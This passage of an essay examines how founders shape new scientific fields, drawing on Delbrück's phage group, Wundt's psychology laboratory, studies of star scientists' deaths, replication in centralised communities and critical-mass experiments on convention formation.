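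Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so their results were almost impossible to compare. Delbrück negotiated what became known as the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers who followed it could build on each other's measurements, which they would have had to start over with any other virus. This gave newcomers a reason to use the standard phages even if they had never met Delbrück, and each new paper on those phages strengthened that reason.

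In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, and was its main teacher for the first three years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a mathematics test, which favoured people who shared his quantitative approach. According to National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, the course ran for 26 years and had well over 400 students. Of the roughly 130 who took one of the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them would have done so anyway, since people who choose such a course are usually already interested in the subject. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people, but later ones attracted hundreds.

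The standard phages, the quantitative style and the annual gatherings continued after Delbrück turned in the early 1950s to studying how the fungus *Phycomyces* responds to light. He had cared more about an idea from the physicist Niels Bohr, that living things would reveal a paradox like those of quantum physics, and had gone into biology partly in the hope of finding one. His successors dropped the idea because genes turned out to work by fairly ordinary chemistry, which they could explain without a paradox.

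The treaty made results comparable, but it also made it harder to see what the seven standard phages left out. Some phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations, but none of the seven does this. André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who had met the phage group but never taken its course, began to work on dormant phages around 1949.

Delbrück deserves much of the credit for the treaty and the course, but he had help. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology. Milislav Demerec, the director at Cold Spring Harbor, made the course possible. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* probably attracted many of the physicists who joined. James Watson, a biologist, said the book's portrait of Delbrück was his main incentive.

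The fungus *Phycomyces* provides a rough check on how much a founder can do. Starting in 1965, Delbrück held eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, and he led or took part in all of them. More than a hundred people attended in total, according to National Academies Press. Delbrück was far more famous by then than he had been in 1945, but *Phycomyces* never became a standard organism as phage had. He used much the same approach in the same place, so the different result suggests that much of the phage group's success came from phage. Phage multiply in half an hour, and they were a good way to study the gene when many people wanted to know what genes were.

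### Experimental psychology

Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist who had become a professor of philosophy, opened a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. Others had done psychological experiments earlier, and *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) tries to explain why a discipline grew from his. It divides early psychologists into forerunners, who did such work but trained nobody to continue it; founders, who had not studied under psychologists but trained some; and followers, whom the founders trained. However original their ideas were, forerunners don't count as founders because they trained no students.

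Ben-David and Collins thought the academic job market explained why founders appeared in Germany. Physiology had high standing but few vacant chairs, while philosophy had more chairs. An ambitious physiologist could therefore move into philosophy and bring his laboratory methods with him. They called this "role hybridization".

*Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980) objects that the explanation may fit Wundt but is very doubtful for anyone else. It adds that Ben-David gave no evidence for his claim that psychologists in Germany wanted to revolutionise philosophy, and did not say whether they won academic recognition.

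Wundt's students had limited success in finding posts at other German-speaking universities. By 1909 he had had seventeen assistants. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four taught abroad, three got permanent posts at other German-speaking universities, and the rest apparently left psychology. The thirteen scholars who wrote their second dissertation, the qualification for university teaching, under him did slightly better, and six of them found positions elsewhere in Germany.

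His influence looks far greater in America. For the laboratory's centenary, *Do Half of America's Psychologists Descend from Wundt?* presented the academic family trees of the 55 psychologists at San Diego State University. Students had traced each person back to his dissertation adviser, then to the adviser's adviser, and so on. Wundt was an academic ancestor of 27 of the 55, as well as 20 out of 31 at Colorado State University and 52 out of 97 eminent American psychologists.

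If ten founders had started American psychology on equal terms and new psychologists had joined their lines as in the urn, the chance of any founder getting half the descendants would have been only about 2%. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain Wundt's share. He had a working laboratory when ambitious Americans were going to Germany for their doctorates, and American universities then hired them to set up laboratories. It took only a few of them to produce that share. Of the 186 people who wrote theses under Wundt, only about 14 were American, judging by their names, and about 136 were German or Austrian. The much larger German group faced a job market with few places for psychologists, so circumstances explain a good deal of the difference between the two countries.

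Family trees also leave out some kinds of influence. William James brought Wundt's student Hugo Münsterberg to Harvard, and six of the San Diego psychologists descend from Wundt through Münsterberg. James is not in their line of descent, though they might have had a different ancestor without his decision.

Academic descent from Wundt is a poor guide to what a psychologist believes. Rod Plotnik, one of the San Diego psychologists, was in the eighth academic generation, counting Wundt as the first, and studied how chemicals in the brain affect dominance in animals. Wundt would probably not have recognised this as psychology. The American branch with the most descendants at San Diego, ten, came through James McKeen Cattell, whose interests Wundt had called "ganz amerikanisch", or thoroughly American. Edward Titchener, who kept closer to Leipzig's methods, had two descendants there.

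Wundt's own students were the first to depart from his views. Wundt thought that psychologists could study only the simpler mental processes by experiment, and that they had to study language, myth and custom historically. Oswald Külpe, one of the three assistants who got a permanent post elsewhere in the German-speaking world, later ran experiments on thinking. The historian Kurt Danziger writes that Külpe and others of his generation repudiated Wundt.

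The laboratory did persist, along with the practice of training doctoral students in it. Subject matter may also have been passed on, though more weakly. Wundt's descendants at San Diego were more often experimental and physiological psychologists, while most of the social psychologists there descended from Carl Stumpf, who had far fewer descendants overall. But this evidence comes from one department and, according to the talk itself, the pattern may not be statistically demonstrable.

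### Molecular nanotechnology

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines called assemblers, which would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. The book popularized the word "nanotechnology", and Drexler became the best-known advocate of this research programme.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine would need to hold many atoms at once, but there wasn't room for that many "fingers", and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his machines didn't need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, already assemble molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which would rule out many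 of the materials Drexler wanted to make. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in December 2003, and neither man persuaded the other.

By then the US government had begun putting large sums into nanotechnology through its National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to Muehlhauser, the initiative largely excluded Drexler and sidelined assemblers in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of this kind, so most of the authors Bettencourt and Kaiser counted in the field can't usefully be called Drexler's followers. Drexler's own research programme attracted little money or scientific attention, although its name persisted.

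Nanotechnology did not fit the urn model, in which newcomers take their views from people already in the field. The chemists and materials scientists who entered nanotechnology already had training, instruments, problems and posts from their own fields, and needed only the name. Delbrück had given his recruits viruses to work on and a course that taught them how, but chemists inspired by *Engines of Creation* had no assembler to experiment with.

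Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates also harmed their own cause by seeking a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of chemists, the people they most needed to recruit. He saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to a cryonicist, whose account may be biased, scientists who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists out.

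Muehlhauser is very uncertain that any of this made a difference, and he allows that doubts about whether assemblers and revival are possible might be the whole explanation. Two of his other cases make that more plausible. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors, and early writers on law and economics liked to tell legal scholars that everything they said about family law was wrong, yet both fields flourished. They had something that medical schools, courts and law faculties could use immediately, whereas nobody could yet build an assembler.

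## What happens when a field loses its leading researcher

If a field depends on one person, it should change when that person leaves. But researchers usually choose when to leave, which makes most departures hard to interpret. Delbrück turned from phage to a fungus in the early 1950s. If phage research had slowed afterwards, nobody could have said whether his departure was the cause or whether he left because he saw it slowing.

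Deaths are more informative than voluntary departures, which may happen because a field is running out of good questions. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because anyone persuades them.

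### How the comparison works

The 452 stars died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still publishing or holding grants. They came from a list of 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, whom the researchers selected for large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy.

Sudden deaths are best for this purpose because a star who expects to die can choose successors and hand over projects. Only 185 of the 452 stars (41%) died suddenly, while 229 died after a long illness. The main results held in separate analyses of each kind of death, though some became less precise.

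Azoulay and colleagues defined one subfield around each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, usually the head of the laboratory in the life sciences. An algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, found the papers most similar to it in title, abstract and subject keywords. It found 72 for a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz. Herskowitz was the last author of twelve papers in his final five years, so he had twelve subfields. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, which matters because a death might change both.

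This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 papers each by the time the star died. For comparison, the researchers looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars had to be within five years of each other in age. One of the matches for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a paper on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. There were 31,142 comparison subfields.

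The comparison is necessary because such narrow subfields rise and fall even when no star dies. In both groups, activity peaked about two years before the date of the star's death and then declined. Suppose the number of papers falls from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison subfields, and to 8.7 in the subfields that lost a star. Someone who looked only at the second group would blame the death for the decline, even though there were about 9% more papers than there would otherwise have been. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if nobody had died. That is plausible here because they did so until the deaths.

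### Collaborators and newcomers

After a field lost its star, papers by people who had ever written with the star fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The 95% range for the second figure, calculated from its standard error, is about 3% to 15%. These counts exclude the stars' own papers, so the changes show that other people's work had depended on the stars. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, followed the same pattern.

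After subfields lost their leading researchers, the number of papers by collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by other researchers rose by 8.6%. The smaller percentage rise could make up for the fall because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. The mix of people doing the research clearly changed, but the estimated rise of about 5% in total output is too imprecise to rule out no change.

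*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered everything that collaborators published, not just their work in the star's subfields. After 112 stars died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. According to MIT News, the study covered 8,220 co-authors, and output fell most among those whose research overlapped most with the star's. The 20.7% fall within the star's subfields is probably larger because some collaborators moved to other topics.

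Azoulay and colleagues concluded from the earlier study that similarity of ideas mattered more than physical or social closeness. Si and Wang (2026) found similar evidence in a working paper, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, which used publications and citations to measure how intellectually similar collaborators were. After an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, output of high-quality work fell significantly only among collaborators who had been intellectually close to the scientist. A star therefore seems to give collaborators something specific to their shared research that a new colleague nearby can't easily replace.

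In the 2019 study, the researchers responsible for the growth were mostly new to the subfield. Most weren't novices, and they weren't rivals who had been waiting for the star to go. They worked on the subfield's central topics but used literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of its work didn't rise. Papers that didn't cite the star increased by 16%, compared with 8% for papers that did. For example, if the leading expert on magnetism in seabirds died, neuroscientists who had never read the magnetism papers might begin to study how the same birds find their way home.

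The newcomers' papers were also unusually well cited. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% of all papers from their year rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number in the least-cited three quarters showed no clear change. Citations measure attention, so this doesn't prove that the new papers were better, but it makes it unlikely that the newcomers were producing only minor work. An index of how far later papers stop citing a paper's predecessors suggested that the new ideas mostly added to the old ones rather than replacing them.

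### Why outsiders stayed away

Far too few of the stars controlled grants or journals for gatekeeping to explain the results. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% in the subfields of the more-cited half of the stars, compared with 4% in those of the less-cited half. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the physicist Aaron Clauset similarly said that stars can have power without using it, because many people in their community are already invested in the success of their ideas. The philosopher Kevin Zollman added that scientists usually have more ideas than time, and that getting a new idea into a tight-knit field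 takes effort. An outsider with five promising ideas, one of them in such a field, may work on one of the other four instead.

Some subfields stayed relatively closed even after the star died. The next table covers only the subfields of the more-cited stars, and each row splits them at the median of one characteristic. The percentages are the changes in non-collaborators' papers, converted from the study's coefficients.

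| Characteristic before the death | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the papers' topics | +22% | +7% |
| Share of references to papers within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Tendency of authors to form closed circles of co-authors | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

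All six rows point in the same direction, which is suggestive. But the first three differences weren't statistically significant, and the −8% is compatible with anything from a fall of 23% to a rise of 11%. These are also only correlations, and subfields with closed circles of co-authors may differ from others in many ways. If the pattern is real, a star's friends can do more to keep a subfield closed than the star did, since more of them hold positions where they decide who gets money and space in journals.

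The newcomers did not publish more overall, so the growth in these subfields doesn't show that science would be better off without its stars. They wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere, and nobody knows what those other papers would have been worth. The growth was also largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, so the study offers little evidence about what stars contributed in their prime.

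### Why a star is not a founder

The subfields were small, but they were part of a very large profession. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and many of them could move into a neighbouring subfield if it became attractive. A new field has few such people. If Delbrück had died in 1943, when the phage group had three members, it isn't clear who would have arrived to take the subject in a better direction, and phage research might have stopped for a while.

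After a researcher dies, others also keep what they have already learned from them. If the stubborn founder in the earlier averaging example had died after three rounds, his followers would have kept the opinion they had reached by then. A study of his death would have found no effect on that opinion, even though he had changed it. The studies of deaths measure the influence a star researcher still has while alive, so they could easily miss most of a founder's early influence on a field.

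Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is beginning, because shared assumptions and methods allow results to build on one another. The phage treaty is an example. They also warn against applying their findings outside the life sciences. Insiders may be more likely to take over from a star in fields where they control very expensive equipment that the research needs. Outsiders may find it easier to enter fields where people mostly work alone.

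### Close-knit communities and reliable results

The studies of leading researchers' deaths don't test whether a community that forms around a few people gets things wrong more often. Testing that would require many claims from many small communities, and a way to check them that doesn't depend on the people who made them.

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found both of these in research on drugs and genes. A database of published findings lists claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene in human tissue. Separately, robots in a large experimental programme had exposed human cells to thousands of compounds and measured how genes responded. The researchers could check 51,292 of the claims against the robots' data. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' result went in the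 same direction.

Since there are only two directions, about half of the claims should match by luck. The researchers found that 55.6% matched, compared with 50.3% when they shuffled the robots' results. The difference is small, but the robots' data are noisy too, and many drugs affect a gene differently depending on the dose and the type of cell. When the researchers kept only the effects that held up across experimental conditions, 60.4% of the claims matched.

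To compare communities, the researchers took 2,493 of these more stable claims, each supported by several papers. They measured how centralised each community was with the Gini coefficient, which here is higher when a few people wrote most of the papers on a claim.

The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high in the most centralised communities as in the least centralised, with a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.48. For example, if 80% of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, about 59% from the most centralised would. Claims also replicated more often when the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods and cited different earlier work. A claim supported by many papers, all from a centralised community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

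Two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time if they shared at least one author, and 88.9% of the time if they shared none. The close-knit communities were therefore more united and less reliable. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that this is a general problem. Sharing data, methods and collaborators helps researchers understand and trust one another's work, and so make progress, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. In Golub and Jackson's terms, the researchers' errors are no longer independent, so they don't cancel out.

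### When ideas don't travel

While Danchev and colleagues looked at who produces the evidence for a claim, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked at who uses it afterwards. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, they followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, containing nearly 1.9 million papers, and asked whether a subfield is more likely to lose popularity suddenly when its ideas circulate among few people.

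One map places papers close together if their authors belong to the same collaborative circles, and another does so if the papers cover similar topics. The average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them shows how far its ideas have spread. A subfield "collapsed" if its yearly citations fell over two years by an unusually large amount for that subfield, and attention stayed low afterwards. By the main definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed.

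Among the 10% of subfields whose ideas had travelled least between social circles, 77.5% reached the age of twenty without collapsing, compared with 90.9% among the 10% whose ideas had travelled furthest. After adjusting for size, growth, age and citations, a fall in the social distance ideas travelled from one standard deviation above average to one below was followed by 74% higher odds of collapse. The same fall in distance between topics was followed by about 50% higher odds. So it seems to be worse for an idea to stay among the same people than to stay on the same topic. This makes sense, because a good treatment for breast cancer doesn't have to be useful to cardiologists.

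Subfields were also more likely to collapse when elite scientists had written a larger share of their papers. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Piero Anversa, whose group claimed that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. One of his papers, from 2002, received 55% of its citations within five years, and its ideas never spread much beyond his circle. Researchers outside the circle couldn't reproduce the group's findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. Unlike most of the stars who died, Anversa and his collaborators sat on editorial boards and NIH review panels. His case is extreme, and most collapses probably don't involve misconduct.

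Citations to a subfield can collapse even when its research was sound, because people stop citing work on a problem once someone has solved it or a better technique comes along. But collapsed subfields led to fewer clinical applications than others, which suggests that researchers in at least some of them had promised too much.

### Does closeness make findings weak?

In both studies, causation could run the other way. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports that a drug activates a gene. Ten other laboratories try to build on the result, fail, and move on without publishing. The first laboratory publishes three more papers supporting its claim. The community publishing on the claim is now very centralised, and the claim will probably fail the robots' test, but centralisation didn't make it false.

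Some of the evidence suggests that good claims attract confirmation because they are good. In the study by Danchev and colleagues, the first papers on claims that later gained strong support matched the robots' results 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims whose support stayed low. The researchers also found that when the group that made a claim was the first to confirm it, the claim's community ended up more centralised than when outsiders confirmed it first. They think the original group may have discouraged outsiders, but outsiders may equally have tried the experiment and failed.

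Kang and colleagues come close to accepting the second explanation. They write that when elite scientists' findings are popular but don't spread, this indicates that others have tried and failed to generalise them. If so, narrow circulation is a useful warning sign, but citing a weak idea more widely wouldn't make it stronger.

Ideas can also fail to spread because outsiders don't understand them. According to research summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026), new ideas now spread much less beyond their home fields than they did four decades ago, and papers with more technical language spread less. A correct result could therefore look like a bubble on Kang and colleagues' maps because the paper reporting it is hard to read.

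I think causation probably runs in both directions. Outsiders do abandon weak claims, but the simplest explanation for two papers from one laboratory agreeing 98.9% of the time is that they share people, equipment and habits, which would produce agreement whether or not the claim was true. The evidence is also less independent than I would like, because James Evans is an author of the replication study, the study of collapse and the paper on collective certainty, and the subfields in the study of collapse come from the 2019 study of deaths. By Danchev and colleagues' own standard, it would be better if unconnected researchers had found the same things with other data.

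An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some claims to one team and others to several independent teams. A founding group of five people couldn't run it on themselves, because they have no independent teams. Such a group is centralised whether its ideas are good or bad, and Kang and colleagues accept that risky projects may need small, dense groups to get started.

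## How large communities filter out individual peculiarities

One person's odd idea has to compete with hundreds of others in a field of five hundred, but with only a few in a founding group of five. This competition doesn't necessarily make large fields alike, because more people also bring more ideas, which give a field more directions it could take. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) used an online game to test whether large groups drift apart for this reason, and found that they converged on similar categories instead. This contradicts the prediction of influential theories in the social sciences.

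### The Grouping Game

The researchers recruited 1,480 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned them to 80 pairs and to networks of 6, 8, 24 or 50 people, with 15 networks of each size. Each group had to find names for a series of 1,500 abstract shapes, in which every shape differed only slightly from the next. Like the colours of a rainbow, the series had no natural borders, so the players had to decide where one category ended and another began.

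In each round, the site matched every player with a random member of their network, or with the same partner every time if they were in a pair. Both players saw the same three shapes. One player, the speaker, also saw which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters. Each player earned 10 cents if the partner picked the right shape and lost 1 cent if not. Everyone played at least 100 rounds, and nobody knew how many people were in their network.

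Players tried nearly 5,000 labels, but each group settled on about three to five. To measure how similar two groups were, Guilbeault and colleagues divided the number of labels that both had adopted by the number that either had adopted. Two groups with three labels each, two of them in common, would score 2/4, or 50%. Independent pairs of players scored 6% on average, networks of 24 scored 35%, and networks of 50 scored 50%. The networks of 50 also drew the borders between categories in similar places, but the pairs didn't.

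Players in larger networks met a greater variety of labels, yet their networks ended up more alike. More time didn't make pairs as similar to one another as the larger networks were. In extra trials with more than 125 rounds, each pair only became more set in its own system.

In *Why Independent Cultures Think Alike When It Comes to Categories*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, Guilbeault explains that a person in a small group will probably end up with a category system peculiar to that person. If the same person joins a large group, he says, "I can predict the category system that they will end up creating". The article also calls the large groups' systems "nearly identical", which exaggerates an overlap of 50%.

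The result is about similarity between communities. It doesn't show that growth makes a community's view more accurate, because there was no correct label and the players earned money only for understanding each other.

### Why a quarter can be enough

Guilbeault and colleagues explain the result by critical mass, the share of a group that must hold an idea before the rest adopt it. They take their figure of 25% from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs and earned money if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a whole group used one name, the researchers added people told to keep using a different one.

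In five of the groups, these planted people made up at most 21% of the members, and by the end only 6% of the other members on average had adopted the new name. In the other five, the planted people made up at least 25%, and at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one comparison, a single extra planted person made the difference between failure and success.

A minority can win like this because people judge by a small sample of recent experience. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name came up more often, tossing a coin if there was a tie. If 20% of the group always use the new name, only about 1% of the other players will choose it too. They barely raise its share, and most of them soon switch back. If 25% always use it, about 3% of the others will choose it, which raises its share to about 28%. About 5% of the others will then choose it, and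 its share keeps growing until everyone has switched.

The tipping point in this calculation is about 24%. Centola and colleagues' own model, which also assumes a memory of 12 encounters, gives 24.3% for large groups. Group size makes little difference to the tipping point, at least between 20 and 100,000 people, but longer memories raise it.

Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates, from simulations and from studies of women in organisations, ranged from 10% to 40%. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point, and models by Iacopini and colleagues suggest that it also depends on how people meet in groups. A researcher who has spent ten years on magnetic coils will also give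 them up less easily than a player in an experiment gives up the name they've been using for a face. When Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the established name to their model, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but a career is probably a stronger bias than they had in mind.

### Common ideas and rare ones

Suppose 30% of people who thought about how seabirds find their way home would come up with magnetism unprompted, and 5% with smell. The next table shows the probability that at least a quarter of a randomly chosen group would have each idea before talking to anyone.

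| People in the group | People needed for a quarter | Chance for the 30% idea | Chance for the 5% idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 6 | 2 | 58% | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 74% | 6% |
| 24 | 6 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 13 | 78% | Less than 1 in a million |

In a pair, one person is enough to reach the threshold, so even an idea that only one person in a thousand would have can win. A group of 50 has a 92% chance of including somebody who thinks of smell, compared with 10% for a pair, but it would need 13 such people to reach the threshold of a quarter. Growth can therefore expose people to a wider variety of ideas and still make the outcome more predictable.

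As groups grow, the common idea's chance rises much less than the rare idea's chance falls. The common idea's chance hardly changes between groups of 8 and 50 people, and it exceeds 99% only in groups of about 500. So large groups are predictable mainly because rare ideas drop out.

Large groups can filter out even ideas that aren't very rare. If 20% of people would think of an idea, the chance that at least a quarter of a group thinks of it falls from 36% in a pair to 19% in a group of 50 and less than 1% in a group of 500. An idea that 30% of people would think of will almost certainly reach a quarter of the group of 500.

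In the Grouping Game, a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, while the great majority occurred to very few. As networks got larger, the common labels more often reached 25%, and the rare ones did so less often.

The exact percentages in the table shouldn't carry much weight, because the 25% threshold comes from Centola and colleagues' experiment, where planted players stuck to one name and had to overturn an established one. Players who typed "crab" could drop it after one failure, and no name was established at the start. However, *The Social Network Dynamics Of Category Formation* (Guilbeault, 2020) found that common ideas benefit from larger groups across a range of thresholds. Some threshold does seem necessary, because a larger group didn't help the more common idea in the voter model, where people copy at random.

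### Where the common ideas come from

Guilbeault also simulated a version of the game in which every label was equally likely to occur to people. Groups were then no more alike than chance would make them, whatever their size. Larger groups were more alike only when some labels were much more common than others to begin with. The shared view therefore came from a leaning that people already had in common, which growth amplified.

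All the players in the real game lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so it isn't surprising that many of them thought of the same animals. A large group of physicists and a large group of chemists might study the same seabird and settle on different answers, each quite predictable from the group's training.

When all members of a group lean the same way, a larger group can make that leaning more likely to prevail. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of copies of the same language model (a system trained to produce text). Two randomly chosen members at a time each picked one of two words and scored points if they matched. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the same word won 63% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes, and 72%, 98% and 100% at the successively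 larger sizes. In the small populations, whichever word got ahead by luck in the first few rounds usually took over.

Luck stopped mattering at a group size of 2 for one combination of model and words, and at about 10,000 for another. This variation is another reason to doubt that founders stop mattering at any particular size.

Large populations sometimes settled predictably on a word that their members hadn't preferred at the start. Copies of Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Their choices depended on recent exchanges, which could outweigh their initial preference. A research community may similarly settle on an idea that few people would think of, if it is easy to explain and build on. But researchers aren't copies of one another, so the simulations probably make large groups look more predictable than they are.

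These results are compatible with the pop song experiment, where "worlds" of about 700 listeners ended up with different hits. That experiment compared people who could see each other's choices with people who couldn't, whereas the Grouping Game compared large groups with small ones. A large field can be more predictable than a small one and still be less predictable than a poll of people who had never spoken to each other.

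The networks in the Grouping Game were also unusually well mixed. In a network of 50, each player met each of the others about twice in 100 rounds. If Price was right that a large field splits into circles of about a hundred people, a rare idea with no chance in the field as a whole could still survive in one of those circles.

### When a minority organises

"Crab" often failed in pairs even when one partner tried it, which suggests that its success in larger groups did not come from describing the shapes best. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this more directly by planting players in six further networks of 24 people. The planted players made up 37% of each network, or about nine people, and had learned to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that other networks had most often called "crab".

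"Crab" came up in all six networks, but "sumo" beat it every time. The other players also adopted the planted labels for the rest of the shapes. So a label's success depended much more on how many people promoted it than on how naturally it fitted the shapes.

The six networks had an overlap of 58%, compared with 35% for ordinary networks of 24. Anyone who saw only these networks might have concluded that the shapes really look like sumo wrestlers. Similarly, six seabird laboratories might all favour magnetism because they reached the same conclusion independently, or because a third of the staff in each took the same summer course.

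Growth removes peculiarities that only one person holds, but a founder's attitude may survive if a sizeable group shares it. Nine founders who agree on a method make up 37.5% of a field of 24, 25% of a field of 36, and less than 1% of a field of 1,000. To keep supporters of the method above a quarter of the field as it grows, they would have to win over about a quarter of the newcomers.

Founders may not need to remain a quarter of a growing field if their method has already become the convention. Someone who wanted to replace it in a field of a thousand would then need about 250 committed people, if the 25% threshold applied, whereas the founders needed nine when the field was small. An organised early group therefore has a large advantage over equally organised reformers who come later. Delbrück made the phage treaty, which got researchers to concentrate on seven viruses, when only a few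 people had to agree.

All six trials used minorities of the same size, so they don't show how small an organised group can be and still win. The planted players also had an easy task, because "sumo" works as well as "crab" once people understand it. A bad research method would be harder to establish, because it keeps producing bad predictions and some of its supporters will eventually notice.

### Simpler languages

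The game explains why certain ideas survive growth, but a large field's shared view is also supposed to be simpler. The best evidence for this comes from invented languages. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of different sizes create new languages, and the larger groups' languages were more systematic. A language is systematic if its words follow rules, for example if the same ending always means upward movement.

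In *The size of a community influences the complexity of its language*, Sexton reports Raviv's explanation that people in a large group have to cope with more variation in the words they hear. Someone with one partner can memorise that partner's odd words, but with many partners memorising becomes a burden, and a rule that everyone can work out is easier. So variety again pushes the group towards a common solution, in this case a simple one.

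*Community size matters when people create a new language*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reports that the small groups differed a lot from each other. Some never developed a systematic grammar, while others were very successful. Raviv suggests that real-world languages with many speakers might therefore resemble each other more than those with few speakers do.

Evidence from real languages is mixed. In *Language Structures May Adapt to the Sociolinguistic Environment*, Lupyan and Dale found that languages with fewer speakers tend to have more complicated word forms, even compared with others in the same family. But they used the number of speakers as a proxy for how many people learn the language as adults. Adults find irregular forms hard, so these learners may simplify a language, and size may matter only because large languages attract more of them. Shcherbakova,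 Michaelis and colleagues (2023) reject the link altogether in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*.

If newcomers cause the simplification, a research field that grows quickly should simplify its ideas more than one that reaches the same size slowly, because it has more people to teach at once. Nobody seems to have tested this. The simplification may also be limited to the basic rules. *Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary* contrasts the simple grammar of languages with many speakers with their large vocabularies, and a large field could likewise have a few principles that everyone accepts and thousands of terms that only specialists know.

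### The median researcher problem

The idea that occurs to the most people may be a bad one, and John Wentworth's essay on the "median researcher problem", mentioned earlier, argues that this is a serious weakness of large fields. Wentworth claims that researchers of roughly median competence, not the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread in a field.

His example is a field in which most people understand statistics poorly. Many of them p-hack, trying different analyses until one passes the test for statistical significance. The most competent researchers can see that the results are worthless, but they are too few to matter. Everyone else finds the results convincing and passes them on. Wentworth concludes that a small community of unusually able people can do better than the whole field, because even the community's ordinary members would reject such work. He offers LessWrong,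 the forum where he published the essay, as a likely example.

The critical-mass calculation gives this argument some support. If 30% of a field would find a flawed result convincing and only 5% would notice the flaw, a large field will accept the result much more reliably than a small one, unless the 5% can persuade others.

Wentworth presents his evidence as weak. He points out that students in fields where many findings fail to replicate score at least a standard deviation lower on intelligence tests than students in fields with good records. But if everyone in a field scored lower, its best researchers would too, so the gap doesn't show that the median researcher is the one who matters. The fields also differ in subject matter, and human behaviour is harder to measure than a planet's orbit, regardless of the researchers' intelligence.

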